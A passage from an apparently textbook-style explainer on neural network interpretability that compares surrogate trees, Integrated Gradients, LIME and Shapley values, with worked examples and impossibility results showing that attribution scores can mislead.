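If no small tree imitates a trained network well, one can train a new network that is easier to imitate. Tree regularisation adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the tree needed to imitate the network, so training balances accuracy against tree size. Tree size changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth estimate of it. Wu, Hughes and colleagues used this method in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) to train networks on medical records of patients with sepsis or HIV. People could simulate these networks more easily than ones trained with the usual penalties on large weights, and the predictions were no worse.

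One small tree may fit badly if the network has to treat different groups differently. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) therefore train the network to resemble a separate small tree in each of several contexts that people define in advance. With one tree or several, the penalty makes it more likely that trees can closely imitate the network, but does not guarantee it, and it cannot help with a network already in use.

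### What 95 per cent agreement leaves out

Bastani and colleagues argue that a tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". Their own stability test is evidence against this. They repeatedly extracted trees from one random forest that predicts diabetes risk. With 2,000 samples per split, two trees shared on average only 52 per cent of their tests, and with 20,000 they shared 67 per cent. Two trees with different tests cannot both restate the same calculation. Frosst and Hinton make no such claim and write that their tree "works in a completely different way" from the network.

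A high rate of agreement can also hide the cases that matter. Suppose a network flags 50 of every 1,000 card payments as fraud. A tree with a single leaf that never flags anything agrees with the network 95 per cent of the time but explains none of the flags. Or suppose a network is 95 per cent accurate and a linear model is 90 per cent accurate. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 95 per cent of cases may be only 90 per cent accurate, which means it has lost the network's advantage over the linear model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely matched a network's numerical predictions but missed its advantage over simpler models, and in several cases did worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

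A surrogate's agreement with the network also holds only for inputs like those on which it was measured. Suppose the bank lends whenever its one-unit network gives a score above 1, which happens when income exceeds debt by more than 2, and every past applicant had a debt of 1. A surrogate that tests only whether income is above 3 then agrees with the network on all of them. But for an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4, the network would refuse the loan and the surrogate would approve it. Trepan's extra queries would be unlikely to reveal this difference, because Trepan generates them from a model of each feature in the training data, where debt is always 1.

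For new applicants who resemble the old ones, the surrogate should match the network about 95 per cent of the time. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends also reporting where a surrogate is unreliable, which at least lets readers know not to trust some of its leaves. A stronger remedy is to prove that the two models agree on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does this for ensembles of trees by compiling each ensemble into the smallest single tree that behaves identically. However, even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard.

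### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin argues against explaining black boxes partly because of these gaps. She would call models that imitate a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. She also objects on practical grounds that anyone who suspects a fault has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

An exact tree agrees with the network on every input, so Rudin's claim that an imitation must be wrong somewhere is false if taken literally. Chang and colleagues keep both models, using the tree for proofs and the network for steering. But an exact tree doesn't help a reader, and Rudin's objection usually holds for imitations small enough to read.

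Bastani and colleagues defend the surrogate tree on more practical grounds. They argue that a model built to be interpretable from the start is often less accurate, and that an engineer has to check explanations of single predictions one by one, whereas one tree shows the whole model at once. Inspecting their diabetes tree revealed a problem with cause and effect, which a physician confirmed. A surrogate can raise a suspicion like this without being faithful everywhere, as long as someone then tests the suspicion on the original model. A defendant or loan applicant who is given the surrogate's reasons as the reasons for a decision usually cannot run that test.

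Frosst and Hinton avoid the objection by discarding the network after training and using the tree to make the predictions. The path through the tree is then the true account of each decision. Rudin expects this switch to lose little accuracy on data in tables. A list of three rules predicts new arrests as well as the court model COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In Frosst and Hinton's experiments, the tree was less accurate than the network by about 2.5 percentage points on digits and 15 on letters.

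## From linear coefficients to feature attribution in networks

Feature attribution explains one prediction at a time, unlike a surrogate tree, which imitates a whole network. In the bank's linear model, our applicant, with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, scored 5 points more than the average applicant. Income accounts for 2 of those points and debt for 3.

The average applicant served as the baseline, the reference input against which we measured the contributions. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and wᵢ for the weight on feature i. In a linear model, feature i contributes

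wᵢ × (xᵢ − xᵢ′)

In a linear model, this number equals three quantities: the slope of the score times the feature's distance from its baseline, how much the score falls if we reset the feature to its baseline, and how much the score rises when we change the feature from its baseline to its input value, whichever other features we have already changed. In a network these three quantities can differ, and the main attribution methods generalise different ones.

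### Starting from the slope

The simplest method uses the gradient of the output f, which for the linear model is the list of weights, (2, −3). Multiplying each feature's entry, ∂f/∂xᵢ, by the feature's value gives gradient times input:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this a reasonable starting point, since people who debug linear models already look at weights times feature values. For our applicant it gives 8 and −3, the two terms of the score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that the method implicitly uses a baseline of zero. To compare our applicant with the average one, we can multiply by xᵢ − xᵢ′ instead, which gives 2 and 3.

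The same rule fails on the bank's one-unit network, which computes 5 × max(0, income − debt − 2) + 1. Its gradient at our applicant is (5, −5), so income and debt get 5 points each. These add up to 10 points, but the applicant scores only 5 more than average. The feature scores therefore violate completeness, which requires them to add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline.

### Averaging the slope along a path

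The network is flat around the average applicant and steep around ours, so the slope at our applicant exaggerates the rise between them. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope over the whole way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

1. Choose a baseline x′, such as an all-black image.
2. Move from the baseline to the input in a straight line. As α goes from 0 to 1, all features change together, each in proportion to its total change.
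3. Compute the gradient at many evenly spaced points on the line and take the average.
4. Multiply each feature's average slope by its total change.

Between the two applicants, the network's hidden unit is off for the first half of the line and on for the second. The average gradient is (2.5, −2.5), so income and debt get 2.5 points each, which add up to the 5-point difference in output. Completeness holds for any network with a gradient almost everywhere, because over a tiny step the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its own change. The method assigns each feature its own term in that sum. In a linear model the slope is constant, so averaging leaves it unchanged and the attribution is again wᵢ × (xᵢ − xᵢ′).

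Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the correct total. They advise users to check the sum and add points if it is off. They also applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, and noticed that several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to find a design flaw in the network that made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

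### Switching features on and off

Other methods need only the network's outputs. They treat each feature as either present, with its value in x, or absent, with some replacement value. For now, we will use the baseline value as the replacement. The bank's linear model then outputs 1 with neither of our applicant's features present, 3 with only income, 4 with only debt, and 6 with both.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full input and records how far the output falls. Here, removing income lowers the output by 6 − 4 = 2, and removing debt lowers it by 6 − 3 = 3.

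LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a linear surrogate around one input:

1. Draw random combinations of present and absent features. For a text, LIME deletes the absent words. For an image, it groups pixels into patches and replaces each absent patch with an average of its surroundings.
2. Run the network on each combination z, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not.
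3. Give each combination a weight π(z), which is larger the more closely z resembles the original input.
4. Fit g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², plus a penalty on complicated surrogates.

The coefficients φᵢ are the scores. The bank's four outputs fit 1 + 2z₁ + 3z₂ exactly, so without the penalty LIME returns 2 and 3 under any weights.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average contribution the player adds, over all orders in which the players could join. For a model, the players are the n features. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. Feature i then gets

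φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S and i) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S without i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. In the linear model, income adds 2 points whether it joins first or second, so its average is 2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which explains the difference from the model's average output over the data. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives wᵢ times the feature's distance from its average, again 2 and 3 for our applicant. They also proved that LIME's own procedure yields exact Shapley values if one drops the penalty and gives each combination with s features present the weight

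(n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s))

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. The weight is infinite when no feature or every feature is present, which forces the surrogate to match the network in those two cases and so guarantees completeness. LIME's original weights, which its designers chose by intuition, do not.

An exact calculation for n features takes 2ⁿ outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, so software estimates the result by sampling. Even a single ordering of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, while Integrated Gradients takes a few hundred at most on such a network.

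All these methods fit a simple function to the network around one input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes eight attribution methods this way, including the ones above, and traces their differences to which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

### Two functions on which the methods disagree

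The function f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) behaves like an alarm that either of two sensors can set off. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small ReLU network that computes it as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1).

At the input, x₁ + x₂ is 2 and the function is flat there, so the gradient is (0, 0). Removing either feature leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged, so occlusion also gives (0, 0). Someone who relied on either method would conclude that neither feature matters, although removing both features would reduce the output to 0.

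On the straight line from the baseline, both features equal α, and their sum reaches 1 halfway. The slope with respect to each feature is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5). Whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) as well.

Now let f = min(x₁, x₂) at (3, 1), again with baseline (0, 0). This is the number of bicycles one can build from x₁ frames and x₂ pairs of wheels, so f(3, 1) = 1. On the straight line from the baseline to (3, 1), there are always three times as many frames as pairs of wheels. The slope along the line is therefore 0 for frames and 1 for wheels, and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1). Shapley values average over the two orders in which the parts can be added. In either order, the first part adds nothing and the second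 completes the bicycle, so each gets 0.5.

The table also includes LIME without its penalty, first with equal weights and then with weights of 1, 2 and 4 for combinations with zero, one and two features present.

| Method | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| LIME, equal weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
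| LIME, weights 1, 2, 4 | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Each result in the right-hand column can be justified. (0, 1) fits the fact that another pair of wheels would make a second bicycle but another frame would not. (1, 1) fits the fact that there would be no bicycle without frames. An even split reflects that neither part is useful alone. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Shrikumar and colleagues object to giving the smaller input all the credit, since this can hide that both inputs are relevant.

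*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains how Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are related. Shapley values average over routes that switch each feature from its baseline value to its final value in one jump. Suppose we instead cut each feature's change into many small pieces, treat every piece as a player, and let the pieces join in random order. As the number of pieces grows, a typical route gets closer to the straight line, and each feature's total gets closer to its Integrated Gradients score. In the bicycle example, the two methods differ only in whether the frames arrive all at once or a little at a time. (The paper prints Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at (5, 1), but its own definition gives 0.5 each.)

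For a linear model, we could ask how much a feature contributed and get one answer. For a network, we have to specify whether we mean the effect of a small change in the feature, how much the output drops when the feature is removed, or the feature's share of the difference between the output and the baseline output. That share also depends on the path taken from the baseline to the input.

### Choosing a baseline

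The baseline determines which difference the scores explain. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the two features scores of (0.5, 0.5). With a baseline of (1, 0), only the second feature differs from the input, so the scores are (0, 1). Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they got sensible results using the typical frequencies of the four letters as the baseline, and also by averaging over several shuffled copies of the sequence.

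Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image. A near-zero output isn't enough by itself. One could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions computed with that photograph as the baseline would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration.

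A black baseline image also has a weakness, because Integrated Gradients gives any black pixel in the input a score of zero (xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0), even if the network relies on that pixel being dark. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data avoids having to pick one, but makes the comparison harder to picture.

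In other cases, the freedom to choose a baseline is useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused loan applicant might want a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then gets no score, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

### The argument for Shapley values

The usual case for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The argument starts from the assumption that every set S of features has a value v(S), and adds four axioms:

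- *Completeness.* The scores add up to the value of all the features minus the value of none.
- *Symmetry.* Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- *Dummy.* A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- *Linearity.* If one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, if a bank averages the outputs of two networks, it can also average their scores.

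Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one formula satisfies all four axioms. Suppose a game has value 1 if every member of some team is present and 0 otherwise. Outsiders get 0 by the dummy axiom, and the members share the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. Any set of values v(S) is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the scores in every other game. The alarm, for instance, is the game for sensor 1 alone plus the game for sensor 2 alone minus the game for both, so sensor 1 gets 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

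Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different list of properties, and argue that symmetry follows from the others. One of these, consistency, means that a feature's score should not drop if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, which shows that symmetry must be assumed separately. A method that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and credits each with what it adds meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions. For the product of three features that are all 1, this method gives essentially all the credit to feature 3, while Shapley values would give each a third.

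A similar argument supports Integrated Gradients. It assumes completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, which requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same scores. According to *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), only methods that follow a path from baseline to input, or average over several paths, meet these conditions. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats symmetric features alike, but averages over several paths, such as Shapley values measured from a baseline, can also do so.

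Sundararajan and Najmi need another axiom for each method to separate the two. Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which means that if the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of its features, the scores are proportional to the feature values. Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity, which means that if increasing a feature never lowers the output, increasing it never lowers its score. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216. Integrated Gradients splits it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley values split it into 170 and 46. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives Integrated Gradients from several other sets of axioms. The theorems are sound, but someone who prefers a different method can reject an axiom.

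Implementation invariance rules out some faster methods. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, works back through the network once, replacing each unit's slope with the ratio of its output change to its input change, both measured from the baseline. This gives non-zero scores for the alarm, but the scores can depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Deep SHAP, a version by Lundberg and Lee, splits credit at each stage. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when a network multiplies three inputs that all equal 1, Deep SHAP gives x₃ half the credit and the others a quarter each if the network computes (x₁ × x₂) × x₃, but gives x₁ the half if it computes x₁ × (x₂ × x₃).

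### What it means to remove a feature

The argument for Shapley values takes v(S) for granted. In a game, a player can stay at home, but a network that takes income as an input needs a number there. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that no way of filling the gap is satisfactory in general. Besides a fixed baseline, there are two common choices:

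- The interventional value averages the output over replacement values drawn from the data without regard to the features that remain.
- The conditional value averages the output over cases that match the remaining features.

Interventional and conditional Shapley values agree if the features are independent. Suppose a model's score is the applicant's income, and the data also contain the tax each applicant paid, which reveals income exactly. For an applicant whose income is 2 above average, interventional values give 2 to income and 0 to tax. With conditional values, knowing either feature determines the score, so whichever comes first adds 2 and the other adds 0. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 1. Both results are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms for their own v(S), which is why Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of methods makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

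Conditional values thus give credit to features that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression in which seven of ten features had zero weight, and conditional values gave those features non-zero scores. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it is supposed to ignore. Kumar and colleagues report the opposite view, that such credit is useful because it can expose a proxy, as when a lender uses neighbourhood in place of race.

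Conditional values also depend on which columns we count as features. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both average 0 and both equal 1 for this input. Knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 0, so each gets a score of 1/2. If the data contain an exact copy of B and we count it as a third feature, A's score rises to 2/3, and B and its copy get 1/6 each. The combined score for the information in B drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model's predictions on real cases are the same.

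In practice, few cases match on several features at once. If each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the applicant. The feature that comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Smoothing helps, but the scores then depend on the amount of smoothing.

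Interventional values avoid these problems by running the network on inputs that may be impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a third feature that is always the product of the first two. For the input (2, 3, 6), removing the third feature might mean running the model on (2, 3, 1). The training data contains no such inputs, yet the model's outputs on them affect the scores. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

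Users may not know whether their SHAP values are conditional or interventional. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values, but their general-purpose procedure, Kernel SHAP, samples the missing features as if they were independent of the rest. Kumar and colleagues point out that it therefore computes interventional values.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) replies to these objections by accepting that neither choice is right in general and arguing that it depends on the purpose. Interventional values are true to the model, so they suit someone who wants to know what the model uses, while conditional values are true to the data. Another reply, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), gives the example of a scientist who studies gene expression in patients with a blood cancer and cares more about the biology than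 the model. It combines both kinds of values in one decomposition, which separates what the model does with a feature from what the feature reveals about other features.

Another reply, proposed in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), is to give up symmetry and average only over orders that fit what we know about causes. Since income determines tax, income would always come first and get the full 2 points. An exact copy, such as that of B, would get nothing and leave the other scores unchanged if we know that the original is its cause. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this but object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the user knows about causes.

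Interventional values or a fixed baseline seem better for explaining what a network computes, because they assign zero to a feature that the network ignores. Both can still give the network impossible inputs, and this problem is worst when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are.

### Whether contributions should add up

Kumar and colleagues also question the linearity axiom, which game theorists have called mathematically convenient and less innocuous than the other axioms. Linearity makes Shapley values reproduce the contributions in a linear model. Giving every feature that matters an equal share would satisfy the other axioms. But Shapley values still give equal shares in a model that multiplies independent features with averages of zero. If two features have values of 100 and 0.1, the output is 10 and each feature gets 5.

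Whether this is a defect depends on the question. An even split fairly describes the effect of removing a feature, because the product drops to zero if either feature returns to its average. It is a poor guide to small changes, since adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by 0.1 and adding 1 to the second raises it by 100. In defence of linearity, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that it is desirable when several models vote, because the scores then combine in the same way as the votes.

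*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with irreducible sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction. It proves that a feature in none of these sets can get a higher Shapley value than a feature in one of them. A small example shows how a feature in none of the sets can get a nonzero score. Suppose a model outputs 1 unless feature 1 is off and feature 2 is on, all four inputs are equally likely, and we want to explain the output when both features are on. Feature 1 alone guarantees that output, so feature 2 is in no minimal set. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.375 and feature 2 has −0.125. Feature 2's score is negative because knowing only that it is on lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. The proof refutes Shapley values as a measure of which features guarantee a prediction, but not as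 a measure of each feature's average contribution to the expected output.

### Stating the choices

Recent work mostly treats these disagreements as a matter of stating one's assumptions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, treats interventional and conditional values as separate variants and notes a property that only the interventional values have. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and sort the methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the set of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through the network. Two methods that make different choices can disagree without revealing anything about the model. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional values by default and discussing conditional ones when features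 are meaningfully dependent.

They also propose a checklist of ten items to report with any attribution, including the exact output under study, the baseline, the number of samples, and whether anyone has tested the scores against the model's behaviour. A completed checklist would let another researcher reproduce the scores, but readers can still misuse them. For example, they warn against reading a feature's score as how much the output would change if the feature rose by one unit.

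Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature, so there is no credit to divide and there are no correlations between features. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0, so for someone with x = 1, whose output is 2, x has a Shapley value of +2. Any change in x would lower this person's output, because 2 is the maximum, but they might reasonably take the positive value as a reason to raise x.

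## Why identical feature scores can hide opposite behaviour

A positive score can mislead about the effect of raising a feature even away from the peak of a curve. Take two networks with a single feature x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

max(0, x − 1)

x − 2 × max(0, x − 1.5)

Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to this difference, and x is the only feature that can receive it. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and every other complete method therefore give x a score of 1 in both networks. But if x rises from 2 to 2.1, the first network's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.9. The table adds two more networks.

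| Network | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 2 | Score of x | Output at x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| x − 2 × max(0, x − 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The third network is flat around the input, yet x still scores 1. The fourth matches the first for every x of 1 or more, but x scores 0 because the output at the baseline is also 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such cases exist at every input, for any number of features, if the class of possible models is moderately rich.

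### The theorem

Suppose someone wants to know how a network's output changes when one feature moves by at most δ in either direction and the others stay fixed. They apply a rule, which may be randomized, to the scores of all the features to decide between two possibilities, for example that the output rises along one line or falls along another.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output rises, and the rule turns the scores into a probability of rejecting it. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

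- Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when the output does rise, taken for the model on which the rule does worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects the null hypothesis when the output falls, again for the worst model.

A perfect rule has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects 30 per cent of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and the two numbers add up to 1 for any other rate of blind guessing. The theorem is that for every rule that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method,

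specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. Linearity has a narrow meaning here. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values satisfy this. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but have not proved one.

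The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values further than δ from its current one, and the baseline must include some of those values. If the baseline is the training data, one example with such a value is enough. Second, the class of models must include those that follow either candidate line within δ of the current value and consist of straight pieces beyond it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption. Linear models do not, and their scores do reveal the behaviour.

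### Why the proof works

Let the input be 2 again, the baseline 0 and δ 0.5. Between 1.5 and 2.5, one model follows the rising line x and the other follows the falling line 4 − x. Both output 2 at the input, so x scores 2 − 1 = 1 in both if they also output 1 at the baseline. In each model, a straight line therefore joins an output of 1 at x = 0 to the model's output at x = 1.5. The slope of this line is 1/3 in the rising model, which outputs 1.5 at x = 1.5, and 1 in the falling model, which outputs 2.5 there.

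For any other score φ, the line starts at 2 − φ. If the baseline is a whole dataset, we solve one equation to find the slope of the outer line that gives the right average output. The equation has a solution because, under the first assumption, some of the data lies where the slope affects the output.

If there are other features, we can let both models ignore them, so those features score 0. The two models then have identical lists of scores, so any rule rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability r for both. The rule is right about the rising model with probability 1 − r and about the falling one with probability r. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − r and sensitivity at most r, which gives the bound.

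The theorem shows that two networks can have identical feature scores and still differ in exactly the behaviour someone is asking about. This is a stronger result than showing that different networks can share scores, which is expected because any short summary leaves some networks indistinguishable.

### Two common uses of scores

The bound applies to two tasks. The first is algorithmic recourse, which means advising people how to change an input to get a better output. Bilodeau and colleagues consider an easy version, in which the adviser only has to say whether raising or lowering a feature gives the higher output on average. The second is finding spurious features, which should not affect a prediction but do, such as a watermark on an X-ray. This requires distinguishing a network that ignores the watermark from one whose output changes by at least ε when the watermark changes.

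Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment affects survival. This inference is unsafe, even though the theorem strictly applies only to features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either has a rule or lacks it. Suppose either of two rules alone would improve a trial's result by 1 point, but both together would leave it unchanged. Each rule then has a Shapley value of 0, although dropping either one from the pair changes the result.

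A score can also change sign without any change in the model. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. The slope with respect to x₂ is −8, so this person needs to lower x₂ to raise the model's output. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, x₂² averages 13 and the Shapley value of x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. A person who read the sign as advice would correctly lower x₂ in the first population but mistakenly raise it in the second.

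### Where the gradient does better

The gradient is not complete and has no baseline. At x = 2, it is correctly 1 for the first and fourth networks in the table, −1 for the second and 0 for the third. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule using the gradient can detect with perfect specificity and sensitivity whether an output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the changes in the feature are small enough. But for complete and linear methods, the bound holds however small the changes are.

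How small the distance must be depends on the network. The proposition is worded as if one distance worked for every model in the class, but the distance in the proof depends on the particular model. For example, the network max(0, x − 2.01) and a network that ignores x both have a gradient of 0 at x = 2, but raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises the first network's output by 0.09.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out when a gradient does reveal something about other inputs. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even if there is a known limit on its slope. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.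 For example, if the slope is 1 at the input and can change by at most 1 per unit of x, the output must keep rising until x has gone up by 1.

They find the same pattern for Shapley values of decision trees, which are informative if the tree's depth has a known limit and uninformative otherwise. This is true even of a sum of one-feature trees, where each feature's Shapley value is exactly its tree's output minus that tree's average output. The score for income is correct at the applicant's income of 4, but a deep tree can output anything at 4.1. Scores for finitely many more inputs do not help, because a deep enough tree can produce all of them using leaves too small to contain any input checked later.

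### From the worst case to trained networks

One objection is that specificity and sensitivity depend on the worst model in the class, so a rule could work on nearly every network that training produces and still fail because of a few contrived exceptions. Günther and colleagues' definition is similarly strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. They leave weaker, probabilistic evidence to future work.

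Bilodeau and colleagues reply first with a family of models too simple for their theorem to cover, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let n be 2 and the input 1, and suppose that in the baseline data x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, so raising x raises the output whenever a is above 0.5. The score is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. The score therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 per cent of the time.

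They prove that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time for any n of 2 or more, if xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1 in the baseline data. The proof also requires x to average 0, a condition missing from the stated result. So the failures need not be rare, but the result depends on the chosen model family and baseline, and none of these models was trained.

The second reply is a set of experiments with trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, on wine origins, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein locations in bacteria and the age of abalone. They also used three image datasets, with handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and computed scores for 20 test inputs per network.

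To find the true answers, the researchers moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10 per cent of the feature's range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. For recourse, the right direction was the one with the higher average output. For spurious features, a network counted as sensitive if its output varied more than in 80 per cent of comparable cases on other inputs. The researchers then tried to predict these answers from the feature scores, using each score's sign and size for recourse and only its size for spurious features, with 40 different thresholds.

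Shapley values and Integrated Gradients came out close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients usually did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with each feature at its minimum. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for the gradient at an input to predict how the output changes a little further away.

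The design of these tests limits what we can conclude from them, especially for images. Each image feature was a single pixel, and the researchers tested ten per image. People usually use a heat map to see which region mattered, and a method could find the right region while failing to predict the effect of slightly brightening one pixel in it. The software also estimated Shapley values for images by masking groups of pixels together, which makes it harder to separate the effects of neighbouring pixels. These problems do not arise with tables, so the poor results for Shapley values there are better evidence. Even so, the tests changed a feature by 10 per cent, whereas Shapley values measure the effect of replacing it with values from the rest of the data.

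Results may be better when the question is closer to the definition of the score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 sentences to compare SHAP scores with the effect of removing patterns from a language model's hidden values. Scores computed for a single sentence contained some information about the direction of the effect, and matched it better than scores averaged over many sentences. But when the comparison included only patterns that were active in the sentence, the single-sentence scores were no better than the averaged ones at ranking patterns by importance.

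### Other properties that conflict

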